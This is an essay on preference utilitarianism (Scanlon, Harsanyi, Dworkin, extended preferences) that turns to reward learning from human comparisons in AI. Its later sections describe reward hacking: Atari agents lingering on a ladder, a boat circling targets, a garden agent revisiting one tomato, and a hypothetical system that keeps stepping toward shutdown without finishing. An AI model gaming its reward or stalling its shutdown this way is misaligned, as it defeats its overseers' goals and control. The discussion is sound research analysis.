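Many people would say that Leila has a stronger claim on public money for schooling than a rich man has for a yacht, however badly he wants it. They think the urgency of a claim doesn't depend only on how much someone wants a thing. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, gives the best-known argument for this view. A man might be willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon argues that this doesn't make his claim on others for help with the monument as strong as a hungry person's claim for help getting enough to eat.

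Scanlon calls a standard for comparing what happens to different people "subjective" if it depends only on those people's preferences, and "objective" otherwise. Utilitarians need such a standard to add up benefits, but Scanlon points out that nearly every other moral theory needs one too, unless it starts from a system of rights that it treats as needing no defence. Preference utilitarians use a subjective standard. Scanlon thinks that subjective standards conflict strongly with our intuitions about urgency, and that in practice we seem to use objective ones. But he describes the reasons for doing so as inconclusive and possibly circular. For example, someone might say that food is urgent because people are entitled to help in getting it, and then argue that they are entitled to help because food is urgent.

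Two decades later, in *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) was less worried about circularity. He argues that a justification for a moral principle can have some moral content as long as it doesn't presuppose that same principle. He also argues that the measures we use in moral argument usually don't measure how well a person's life goes from her own point of view. Rawls's "primary social goods", such as income and liberties, cover only what social institutions are responsible for providing, so two people with the same primary goods can differ greatly in happiness and success. Scanlon could therefore agree that the monument would do its builder more good than food would do the hungry person, and still hold that others have a stronger duty to provide the food.

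A preference utilitarian can't easily separate the two questions, because she thinks we should do whatever satisfies people's preferences most. Some philosophers reject this view. Thomas Nagel wrote that anyone has a reason to want his headache to stop, but that other people have little reason, if any, to care whether he climbs Kilimanjaro, even if his own reason to climb it is much stronger than his reason to want the headache gone. Fehige and Wessels also quote Rawls's remark that the strength of a desire is no more a reason to satisfy it than the strength of a conviction is a reason to think it true. But if we could put Nagel on the summit by pressing a button, it seems strange to think we would have no reason to press it. More plausibly, his ambition has some claim on us, but a weaker one than its strength suggests.

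### Needs and wants

We often explain urgency by saying that the hungry person needs food, whereas the builder only wants a monument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a disagreement about whether needs matter in their own right. Brian Barry argued that a statement about what someone needs is incomplete until we add what she needs it for, so only the ends matter. For example, an arsonist needs a match to start a fire, but this gives us no reason to hand him one. David Wiggins replied that a person has a "categorical" need for whatever she must have to avoid harm, and that we don't have to specify any further purpose.

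A preference utilitarian can accept Barry's view, since she already treats preferences for means in this way. Whether she can accept Wiggins's view depends on what counts as harm. If people are harmed only when their preferences are frustrated, the utilitarian sum already counts that harm. If they can be harmed in some other way, giving needs extra weight because of that harm introduces objective value.

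Deciding which preferences should get the extra weight is also hard. If a theorist doubled the weight of every preference for food, she would double a well-fed man's wish for a second pudding. She could avoid this by counting only unmet needs, but then she would have to decide what people need, and opinions about that change. Many people now regard refrigerators and internet access as necessities, although earlier generations would have called them luxuries. If a wish for internet access has a strength of 10, it would count for 10 before the theorist reclassified it and 20 afterwards, even if the wish had grown no stronger.

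### Ada and Ben

Suppose Ada lacks food and Ben wants to build a monument to his god. We can help only one of them, and helping either would cost the same. Assume for now a common scale on which the food is worth 40 to Ada and the monument 60 to Ben.

Suppose Ada's preference has a strength of 40 and Ben's has a strength of 60. If we go by strength alone, we should help Ben. We might instead divide each strength by the distance between the worst and best outcomes for that person. If this range is 50 for Ada and 120 for Ben, Ada's claim scores 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80 and Ben's scores 60 ÷ 120 = 0.50, so we should help Ada. But if Ben's range is 70, his claim scores 60 ÷ 70 = 0.86, and we should help him. A third rule doubles the weight of preferences for food.

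| Rule | Ada's food | Ben's monument | Whom we should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength on the common scale | 40 | 60 | Ben |
| Strength divided by range, with a range of 120 for Ben | 0.80 | 0.50 | Ada |
| Strength divided by range, with a range of 70 for Ben | 0.80 | 0.86 | Ben |
| Strength with food doubled | 80 | 60 | Ada |

Only the last rule favours Ada regardless of Ben's range, and it does so because of what she wants. If Ada had a preference of strength 40 for a monument and Ben had a preference of strength 60 for food, the same rule would favour Ben by 120 to 40. The rule therefore conflicts with content neutrality.

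Dividing by range respects content neutrality, but the result can depend on outcomes that nobody is considering. Ben's range might be 70 until we remember that vandals could desecrate his god's shrine, which he would find 50 units worse than anything else on our list. His range then rises to 120, and he loses to Ada. It would be odd to deny him his monument because he would hate something that no one proposes to do.

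### Where the common scale comes from

We can't learn from Ada's and Ben's preferences that the food is worth 40 and the monument 60. We can use each person's choices between gambles to assign numbers to outcomes, but the unit is arbitrary. If we multiplied all of Ben's numbers by ten, they would represent the same choices, but his monument would be worth 600. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) concludes that we can never learn from data about choices how intense such preferences are, so whoever adds them up has to choose the scale.

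Dividing by range is one way to choose a common unit. Ben's score of 60 ÷ 120 would still be 0.50 if we multiplied both figures by ten, so we can calculate it without already having a common scale. Economists call adding up these scores "relative utilitarianism". *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) finds that relative utilitarianism, Harsanyi's rule and several other well-known rules add up comparable utilities and differ only in the unit they implicitly use. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives relative utilitarianism from a set of axioms, at least one of which concerns how society's ranking should change when individuals' preferences change. The axioms may be reasonable, but they don't follow from Ada's or Ben's preferences. Dividing by range also assumes that the gap between the worst and the best outcome should count equally for everyone. That assumption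 could be a principle of fairness or a guess about psychology, but we can't infer it from their preferences.

Extended preferences seem to offer a way to get the scale from preferences. If everyone would rather be Ben without his monument than Ada without her food, perhaps Ada is worse off. Harsanyi thought that well-informed people would agree about such comparisons, because differences in taste have causes, and we can include those causes in the description of each life. Greaves and Lederman reply, following John Broome, that including the causes doesn't remove the disagreement. Suppose Olga values intellectual achievement more than money, and Neil values money more. Even if the description of each life includes the tastes and upbringing that go with it, Olga may prefer an academic's life to a banker's, and Neil may prefer the banker's.

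It is also unclear what these attitudes are. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, Adler rejects Harsanyi's version, which relies on a spectator's empathy, and proposes that ranking one person's life above another's is a judgement about who is better off. Greaves and Lederman object that a judgement isn't a preference, so Adler's proposal can't show that the comparison comes from preferences. They think extended preferences are real preferences, such as preferring to be Queen Victoria rather than Spartacus, but that they lead to a trilemma.

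First, people may disagree with Emily about what it would be better to have if one were Emily. Suppose Emily and Faruk each want to live in the city and not in the country. Suppose also that everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Emily in the country than Faruk in the city, and would rather be Faruk in the country than Emily in the city. If we respect each person's preference about their own life, and also respect every unanimous preference, we get a circle:

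1. Emily in the city is better off than Emily in the country, because she prefers the city.
2. Emily in the country is better off than Faruk in the city, because everyone agrees.
3. Faruk in the city is better off than Faruk in the country, because he prefers the city.
4. Faruk in the country is better off than Emily in the city, because everyone agrees.

Assuming that everyone defers to Emily about her life and to Faruk about his would avoid the circle, but people don't always defer. Olga might think so little of a banker's values that she would want them frustrated even if they were her own. If we let her view override the banker's own, we abandon the preference-satisfaction theory.

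Second, we could require a rational person's preferences to respect all the facts about who is better off. People would then have to defer to Emily about her own life, but they could still disagree about whether her life is better than Faruk's. Whenever they did, neither life could be better, and they couldn't be equally good either. In a large population, almost every comparison would fail, because if even one person regarded education as a misfortune, we couldn't say that more of it made anyone better off than someone else.

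Third, we could require rational preferences to match those facts exactly, so that all rational people agreed. But Robert's rational preferences might then have been different if Sarah had never existed, even if he cared nothing about her, because his must agree with hers. The theory also becomes circular, since one life is better than another if rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer the better life.

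Greaves and Lederman suggest two alternatives. One uses the structure of each person's ranking, for example by treating outcomes that are equally far up two people's lists as equally good for them. Then a move from second place to first counts the same for everyone, even if Ada moves from hunger to a full stomach and Ben moves from granite to marble. The other alternative assumes basic facts about how much people want things, such as that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another child does. Such facts would make sense of the 40 and the 60, but we can't find them in the two rankings.

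Adding up different people's preferences therefore requires an assumption that doesn't come from their rankings, so a preference utilitarian can't reject extra weight for needs merely because it comes from outside people's preferences. But doubling the weight of food favours one of Ben's preferences over another, whereas changing his unit scales them all equally.

### Explaining urgency without a special weight

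A preference utilitarian can agree that food is usually more urgent than a monument while denying that the preference for food needs extra weight. Ada has to eat to do almost anything else she wants. Suppose her preference to stop feeling hungry has a strength of 12, and food will certainly satisfy it. Food will also raise her chances of seeing her daughter grow up (strength 30), becoming a carpenter (strength 20) and singing in a choir (strength 6) by 50 percentage points each. The food is then worth 12 + (0.5 × 30) + (0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 6) = 40 to her. Food scores highly for nearly everyone because nearly everyone has many other preferences that depend on eating.

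Scanlon's example is also weaker evidence of how strongly the builder wants his monument than it seems. The builder would give up a decent diet, not food altogether, because he has to stay alive to finish the monument. If eating well instead of badly is worth 15 to him, his willingness to eat badly shows that the monument is worth more than 15 to him. It doesn't show that the monument is worth more than 40 to him, let alone more than food is worth to Ada.

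Monuments also cost more than meals. If Ben's would cost £50,000 and we can feed someone like Ada for £500, the same money could feed 100 people. Feeding them would be worth 100 × 40 = 4,000, compared with 60 for the monument. Ada also can't wait a year for food, as Ben often can for his monument.

Another reason to favour needs in public rules is that officials can check whether someone is malnourished more easily than they can check how much he wants a monument, and people would exaggerate if stronger preferences earned them more help. Suppose that for every 100 people who apply for a monument, one would gain 60 units of utility from it and the others only 10. The average gain is (60 + 99 × 10) ÷ 100 = 10.5, so a rule that puts food first does better if each hungry person gains 40. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* gives a related argument for social rules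 that remain sound when we are unsure how intense people's preferences are. Here, officials favour needs because they are a good guide to strong preferences, not because satisfying them has extra value.

Needs are a useful proxy for preferences only when we lack better information. Griffin describes a group of scholars who can have either exercise equipment, which they need for their health, or an extension to their library, which they value more. He thinks it would be odd to say we should give them the equipment. Since we already know what they prefer, we don't need to infer it from their needs.

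These replies cover most real cases, but we can describe Ben so that none of them applies. Suppose he knows from experience what it is like to go hungry for weeks. He would still rather build the monument and then starve than eat well and never build it. He has wanted this for 20 years, and he doesn't expect to enjoy looking at it. The two kinds of help cost the same, neither can wait, nobody else is affected, and no one will learn of our decision, so it can't encourage others to exaggerate. If the monument is still worth 60 to him and the food 40 to Ada, a preference utilitarian has to help Ben.

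This conclusion is uncomfortable, but our intuitions about the case may not be reliable. We have never been able to measure anyone's preference for a monument so confidently, and we may keep suspecting that Ben is exaggerating or will change his mind. Still, many people would help Ada even if they had no doubts about the figures. They can't defend this by saying that food serves her other ends, because the 40 already includes those ends.

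### Giving needs extra weight only between people

A theorist might accept Ben's own ranking when only his good is at stake, and double the weight of food only when comparing him with someone else. She would then avoid telling the scholars to take the exercise equipment. But this can make her ranking of outcomes circular. Suppose Ben is hungry too, and food is worth 45 to him. We can give food to Ada, give food to Ben, or help Ben build his monument.

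- Food for Ben is better than food for Ada, by 90 to 80.
- Food for Ada is better than the monument, by 80 to 60.
- The monument is better than food for Ben, because he prefers it and Ada gets nothing either way.

Whichever option she picks, another is better. If she doubles the weight of food in every comparison, her ranking is no longer circular, but she has to give Ben food when he would rather have the monument. Scanlon doesn't have this problem, because he asks what people can claim from each other and doesn't have to rank every outcome by its total value.

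She could instead give extra weight to people who are badly off, whatever they want. Suppose Ada's welfare is 10 without the food and 50 with it, while Ben's is 100 without the monument and 160 with it. If she adds up the square roots of people's welfare, helping Ada adds √50 − √10 ≈ 3.9 and helping Ben adds √160 − √100 ≈ 2.6. This favours Ada without doubling the weight of food, and it never reverses anyone's own ranking, because a higher number always has a higher square root. Philosophers call this kind of view prioritarianism.

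However, prioritarians no longer maximise the sum of preference satisfaction, and they need a common scale for how well off people are as well as for how much they gain. They also wouldn't always choose to feed Ada. If Ben's welfare were 10 without the monument and 70 with it, building it would add √70 − √10 ≈ 5.2, more than feeding Ada would, so they would build it. Someone who would still feed Ada thinks that hunger itself deserves special weight.

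### Malicious and external preferences

Some utilitarians give certain preferences less weight for openly moral reasons. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi excludes antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice from total social utility. He argues that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help them hurt someone else out of malice.

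Suppose 1,000 people each want Carla to go without medical treatment, with a strength of 1, purely because they dislike her. Carla wants the treatment with a strength of 400. On the unweighted sum, treating her gives 400 − 1,000 = −600, so we should leave her untreated. If we exclude the malicious preferences, we should treat her. Goodwill alone doesn't justify the exclusion, because we could feel goodwill towards all 1,001 people and try to satisfy as many of their preferences as possible. Harsanyi also needs the claim that people have no right to have their malicious preferences counted, which is a moral claim about the content of a preference, and he states it openly.

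In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin objected to counting a wider class of preferences. He distinguished a person's preferences about what she will have from "external" preferences about what others will have. In one of his examples, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. To add some numbers, suppose 100 people want to swim, 120 want to see plays, and 50 would use neither but want the pool because they admire athletes. If all these preferences are equally strong and we count everyone's, the pool wins by 150 to 120. If we leave out the external preferences, the theatre wins by 120 to 100.

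Dworkin described counting external preferences as a form of double counting, since each swimmer benefits both from his own preference and from the preference of someone who wants him to have the pool. H. L. A. Hart replied that we count each person's preference only once, and that leaving out the admirers' preferences would mean not counting them at all. Hart seems right, because the admirers and the swimmers are different people with different wants, whereas we counted one want of Ana's twice when we counted her exam as well as her career.

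Dworkin's argument from equality is better. If many citizens want scarce medicine to go to white patients, and we count those preferences, black patients will get less because others think them less worthy of concern. Affection can cause a similar problem without any prejudice. Suppose Iris and Jonas have the same illness, and each has a preference of strength 50 for getting the only dose of a drug. Iris also has 20 friends, each with a preference of strength 3 that she get it, and Jonas has none. The preferences for Iris total 110 and those for Jonas total 50, so Iris gets the drug. It seems unfair that Jonas should miss out on treatment because he has no friends.

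But excluding every external preference goes too far if the theory is also supposed to measure people's welfare. A father's wish for his daughter to recover may be the strongest preference he has. We can count it as part of his good and exclude it only when we decide who gets the drug. Similarly, Harsanyi can exclude malicious preferences from the social total without denying that a malicious person gets something he wants when Carla goes untreated.

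A preference utilitarian who wants to help Ada could openly say that people owe each other help with hunger before help with their projects. She would then have to give up the claim that only preferences determine what we should do, and explain what makes hunger special, as Dworkin does for equal treatment. But she wouldn't have to pretend that Ada wants food more than Ben wants his monument, or that the food would do Ada more good.

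## Learning from people's choices what they want for its own sake

A preference utilitarian who gives no weight to preferences for means has to find out which preferences those are. Engineers face the same problem when they train an AI system to do what people want, because they usually infer this from people's choices, and people choose means as well as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or she may dislike them and eat them only for her health, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream.

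### From comparisons to a reward function

In machine learning, a reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state or action. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high total of these numbers, so the reward function defines what the training aims at. It is hard to write down a function that captures what people want, so developers often learn one from comparisons. They show a person two short paths, each a sequence of states and actions, and ask which she prefers. They then look for the rewards that would make her answers most probable, usually on this assumption:

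probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards along the two paths. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If A's total is higher by 2, it is about 88 per cent.

Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised this method in 2017. It treats people as judging a path only by the rewards along it, but people also care about where a path leads. A chess player who wants only to win will usually prefer a sequence of moves that captures the queen, because she expects it to help her win. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore propose a different score:

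score of a path = rewards along the path + value of the state in which it ends

The value of a state is how much reward the person expects from then on.

Suppose Alice values the taste of ice cream at 3 and the taste of vegetables at −1, and expects vegetables to give her health benefits worth 6. Vegetables score −1 + 6 = 5 and ice cream scores 3, so she chooses vegetables about 88 per cent of the time. If the algorithm ignores her expectations, it infers that vegetables are worth 2 more to her than ice cream, although she likes their taste 4 less. An equally healthy ice cream would score 3 + 6 = 9, but the assistant would keep cooking vegetables.

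The assistant can also make the opposite mistake. If Alice loves vegetables and the assistant assumes she eats them for her health, it may offer her vitamin pills instead.

### A means, an end and a long wait

Marklund and colleagues use a three-state model to show that treating a means as partly an end can be disastrous, even though it would encourage the system to do what people do on the way to their goals.

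The system starts in a common state, where it earns nothing. Whenever it tries to leave, it has a small chance of reaching the means, where it earns −1. From there it can move to the end, which is worth M, and then it returns to the common state. It can also stay at the means for any length of time.

Suppose M is 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100 per step. A system that pursues the end spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. Its total reward is 0 − 1 + 20 = 19 over 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it assigns the means a reward of 1 instead of −1.

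| What the system does | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the end | 19 ÷ 102 ≈ 0.19 | 21 ÷ 102 ≈ 0.21 |
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stays at the means | −1 | 1 |

A system trained on the learned function stays at the means forever, which is the worst it could do according to the true function. It can reach the end only once in about 102 steps, so the 20 units it gets there average less than 0.2 a step. The system therefore stays at the means if the learned function gives them any credit above 20 ÷ 101 ≈ 0.198 a step.

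The model also gives a precise sense to "conflating" a means with an end. Being at the means saves a wait of about 100 steps, each worth about 0.186, so its value is about 18.6 higher than the common state's. The end's value is about 19.8 higher. A function conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

With β at 10 per cent, the means gets (0.9 × −1) + (0.1 × 18.6) = 0.96, and the system stays there. The lowest β that has this effect is about 6 per cent.

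Marklund and colleagues prove three theorems. The first is that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to this failure if the end is valuable enough and hard enough to reach. With 10 per cent conflation, their proof guarantees the failure when M is above 900 and the chance of leaving the common state is below 1 in 30, though in the example it happens with a much smaller M.

The second theorem shows how conflation can arise. Suppose people judge paths by reward plus value, while the algorithm assumes that they judge by reward alone. Suppose also that it has unlimited data, that each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and that chains of comparisons link all the states. The two steps then have the same reward, that of their starting state, and differ only in the values of the states they lead to. The algorithm therefore learns the value function, plus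 a constant, and treats it as the reward function. In the example, the reward it learns for the means would be 18.6 higher than for the common state. With longer paths, it learns some mixture of reward and value.

The third theorem combines the other two results. Suppose the algorithm learns this way in the three-state model and people's values are accurate. Then the system stays at the means whenever M exceeds a threshold. If the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100, the threshold is only about 1.01.

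The first and third theorems apply only to this small environment. The definition of conflation is also restrictive because it requires the same proportions of reward and value in every state, and according to the paper, real learned functions probably won't satisfy it exactly. The paper suggests that the problem will arise more widely where the system can't often return to states with high reward but can easily linger in states with high value and low reward. Many language models learn from comparisons of single responses, where the choice between these models of preference makes little difference. The choice matters more when a system carries out a long task and people judge only part of it.

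### Ladders, tomatoes and therapists

Something similar has happened in video games. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained systems to play Atari games using reward functions learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder to reach a key, but one system stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, a system moved left and right below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him. It sometimes jumped and missed, but Marklund and colleagues attribute this to a different fault, in which the learned function seems to have rewarded near misses.

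*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports another case from a simulated garden. The true reward function rewards watering each tomato, which happens on the first visit to its square. A function learned from a large set of preferences instead rewarded every entry to a tomato square, so the system stayed on one square and left the other tomatoes dry. The paper describes this as confusing an instrumental goal with a terminal one. But the judges' expectations may not have caused the confusion, because an algorithm could make the same mistake by failing to distinguish first visits from later ones.

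Handwritten rewards can have the same effect. In a boat-racing game, designers rewarded hitting targets along the course, and the system drove in circles, hitting the same targets without finishing a lap. So the Atari results alone don't show that learning from choices is worse than the alternatives.

Marklund and colleagues also describe two hypothetical cases. In the first, a therapist treating someone for compulsive handwashing may ask him to hold off for a minute, and then for longer. If an AI therapist learned to treat the one-minute exercise as an end, it could repeat the exercise forever, since curing the patient would end its reward. In the second, a system that people want to shut down might be rewarded for each step towards shutdown, and so keep taking such steps without ever finishing. It would stay on because training led it to value the approach to shutdown for its own sake,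 rather than because it needs to keep running to reach its goals, which is the usual worry.

### Paying for progress

There is a safe way to reward means. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that we can add a bonus of the following form to every move from a state s to a state s′ without changing which ways of acting are best:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and γ is the discount factor, the number by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each step of delay. If γ is 1, the bonus is the change in potential.

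In the three-state model, we could set the potentials at 0 for the common state, 18.6 for the means and 19.8 for the end. The system then gains 18.6 on reaching the means and 1.2 on reaching the end, and loses 19.8 on returning to the common state, so the bonuses cancel over each round trip. The earlier trouble came from rewarding the system for being at the means. Now staying there brings no bonus, so the system still earns −1 a step and has no incentive to linger.

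Alice's expectations affect her choices in the same way as such a bonus. When two paths start in the same state, the part of her judgement that comes from her expectations depends only on how much each path raises the value of her situation. An algorithm that recorded this as a reward for progress could still rank courses of action correctly, but only if it recorded the reward accurately. According to Marklund and colleagues, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues studied a related reward function that measures how good each action is compared with the best one available. In theory, this function leaves the best ways of acting unchanged, but systems trained on learned approximations of it did poorly in a set of test environments.

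The 1999 result also implies that behaviour can't always reveal what someone wants for its own sake. Suppose one version of Alice wants only to be healthy. Another also likes every step towards health and dislikes every step away from it just as much. If both plan perfectly, they will make the same choices whatever options we give them. An assistant serving Alice doesn't need to know which version she is, because both rank its possible ways of acting in the same order.

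### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy try to remove the confusion by learning a person's rewards and values together. This is possible because a state in the middle of a path contributes its reward to the score, while the last state contributes its value. If people like paths that end with capturing the queen, but don't care whether a longer path includes the capture once they can see who won, the algorithm can infer that the capture was a means to winning.

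The method doesn't require the person's beliefs to be true. In a simulation, two artificial choosers both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One falsely believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, so it gave high values to the other corners. The two chose differently, but the algorithm recovered the same goal from each. When it compared short paths that never ended in the same state, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

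Learning was faster when both paths ended in the same state, because the chooser then expected the same future after either one. Similarly, we can ask Alice which meal she would choose if both left her equally healthy. But this works only if she accepts that premise. If she doubts that any ice cream could be healthy, her answer will still reflect what she expects it to do to her health.

The theory behind the method rests on two assumptions. First, a person's preferences between whole futures match a sum of rewards for the states and actions they contain. Second, she prefers one partial path to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following the first to the one she imagines following the other. Neither assumption implies that health is a better thing to want than ice cream. A sum of rewards can't represent a wish for one's life to improve over time unless each state's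 description includes what came before. The simulated choosers followed the proposed model apart from random noise, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model fits real people.

### Asking people to judge differently

Another approach is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) with a game about driving a vehicle to a destination. Each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the destination earns 50. One path may collect a coin while another brings the vehicle closer to the destination. People who judge by the points earned so far will prefer the first path, and people who judge by how well the vehicle is driving will prefer the second.

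In one experiment, 39 people saw the points each path had earned, 43 saw how far it fell short of the best possible driving, and 42 saw neither figure. Seeing either figure moved people's choices towards judging by that figure. In a second experiment, with ten people in each group, training had the same effect. But a reward function learned from the answers of people trained to judge by points so far did comparatively poorly. Training people to judge by the quality of the driving gave better results than no training. When other participants moved to a new game after training, only the habit of judging by points so far carried over, perhaps because the alternative was more tiring to apply. Rewording the question also had some effect, but it was significant only for some ways of judging and some settings.

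So the wording of a question and the training people get before answering it can affect whether their answers describe ends or progress towards them. But everyone in these experiments had learned the scoring rules beforehand. The researchers changed how people applied a goal they had been given, which is easier than finding out what Alice wants from her dinner.

We could also ask people why they chose as they did. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a stated reason to each comparison. Their method represents each path as a vector and converts the reason into a direction in the same space. It then splits each path's vector into a part along this direction and a remainder, and trains the reward function to explain the choice mainly by the first part.

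In one test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training on the "pick" task the larger cube was always red, so a reward function could fit the data by favouring red cubes. The researchers then swapped the colours. Without reasons, a function trained on that task alone ranked 54 per cent of pairs correctly, and one trained on two tasks ranked 60 per cent correctly. Adding the reason that the cube was larger raised this to 82 per cent, and giving the reason for only a quarter of the pairs still produced 78 per cent. But when the researchers trained on four tasks, the same version of the method scored 86 per cent on the "pull" task after the swap, compared with 91 per cent without reasons. A program generated all the choices and reasons, whereas people may give vague or mistaken ones.

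More importantly, the method separates relevant features from irrelevant ones, but not ends from means. One of the reasons in a later test was that the robot keeps a firm grasp while steering towards the goal. A firm grasp is relevant, but it is presumably a means. Similarly, Ana might say she chose a revision course because it would help her pass anatomy. A system that stopped there would treat passing the exam as an end. To find something she wanted for its own sake, it would have to keep asking why.

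### When we don't assume how people plan

All these methods assume something about how people turn wants and beliefs into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could infer without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. So even if we knew what Alice would do in every situation, we could explain it in any of these ways:

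- Alice wants nothing, and her planner would produce the same behaviour whatever she wanted.
- At each moment Alice wants to do exactly what she does, and she plans perfectly.
- At each moment Alice wants to avoid what she does, and she always picks the option she wants least.

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory, and show that in any reasonable programming language these three explanations are among the simplest. They argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account will be longer because it has to describe many human biases in detail. Every realistic account also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and plans as if trying to avoid it. Asking Alice what she wants doesn't avoid the problem by itself, because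 her answers are more behaviour to explain.

They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are more likely and what counts as roughly rational. This may seem to imply that a preference utilitarian needs objective values just to find out what people prefer.

### Whether the assumptions are about value

Wanting something typically involves trying to get it. "Want" therefore loses its ordinary sense in the mirror-image theory, on which Alice always pursues what she wants least, and in the theory on which she wants nothing. We need a view about what preferences are to reject these theories, but we don't need to decide what is good for anyone. The same view applies whether the preference is for vegetables, poetry or pinball.

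Assumptions about what Alice expects concern her beliefs. If she thinks vegetables prevent colds, that is a fact about her even if they don't. We also make assumptions about her psychology, such as how often she chooses carelessly or how far ahead she looks. These may be wrong, and her choices can't test them all at once, but they don't require us to rank health above the taste of ice cream.

Keeping values out of the standard of rationality is harder. When Ana pours a drink instead of revising, the system could infer that she wants the drink more, or that her planner has failed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people disagree about such judgements, and that the same person's judgement can change with the order of the questions. Designers rely on Ana's preferences if they count her drinking as a mistake because it conflicts with how she ranks her evenings when she thinks calmly,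 but they rely on their own values if they count it as a mistake because they think nobody could reasonably want to drink on a weeknight.

Assumptions about which wants are likely can hide a value judgement in the same way. Suppose a system sees a man counting blades of grass. Before watching him, it gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to his wanting this for its own sake, because few people do. He then turns down easier ways to earn money and counts when nobody is watching. If this behaviour is 100 times as likely from someone who wants to count grass for its own sake, the probability rises to about 9 per cent. Further independent evidence of the same strength would raise it to about 91 per cent. The factor of 100 is an assumption about psychology, and the starting figure is a guess about how common the want is. But if the designers had set the starting figure at zero because they thought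 grass wasn't worth counting, that would have been a value judgement, and no evidence could have raised the figure.

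## Combining people's preferences in an AI system's objectives

An assistant that serves many people needs to know more than what one person wants for its own sake. Developers usually train such a system by collecting comparisons from many people and fitting a single reward function to all the comparisons. A preference utilitarian would like that function to measure total preference satisfaction, but it often measures something else, partly because of the questions developers ask and partly because of how the fitting combines the answers.

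### What people's answers are about

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, distinguish three kinds of preference. Elicited preferences are whatever a training procedure collects. Welfare preferences concern only how outcomes affect the person's own welfare. All-things-considered preferences reflect everything she cares about, including law and morality. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can produce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence about their immediate welfare. But some of them might oppose releasing the model once they thought about the writers, whom the developer hasn't asked.

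Developers often ask raters which response is more helpful or less harmful, so many answers don't show what the rater wants. A rater who enjoys a cruel joke can still mark it as harmful. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They tested reward functions on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A function trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 52 per cent of the prompts, one trained only on harmlessness did so for 4 per cent, and one trained on both did so for 25 per cent. (The harmlessness function was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers to ordinary questions.) The mix of questions therefore weighted helpfulness against harmlessness, but the weighting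 did not come from how much anyone wanted either.

A preference utilitarian should treat such answers as evidence about what people want, and she can give some evidence more weight without giving anyone's preferences more weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest relying more on raters whom a harm directly affects, partly because they tend to know more about it. Suppose 90 raters guess that the targets of a certain insult want to avoid it with a strength of 1, while ten raters who have been targets report a strength of 20. Relying on the ten gives a better estimate of the targets' preference, which she then adds to the sum without extra weight.

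### A voting rule inside the training method

Even if everyone reports what they want, pooling the reports may not add up the strengths of their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the options and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. In preference learning, a response's score is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other responses. The result assumes that the developer has unlimited data and compares every pair equally often.

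Suppose 60 people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Share won against each of the others | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The learned reward function ranks B highest, although a majority prefers A to each of the alternatives. If the developer had left out C, A would have won by 60 to 40. Including C changes the result because 40 people place it between B and A, so their preference for B over A earns B two points instead of one. But their ranking doesn't show that they want B twice as much, and they might be nearly indifferent between all three. In effect, the procedure weights their preference by the number of responses that happen to fall between B and A, and there is no justification for that weighting.

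The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the 60 people falsely report the order A, C, B, then A has 120 points, C has 100 and B has 80, so they get the response they want.

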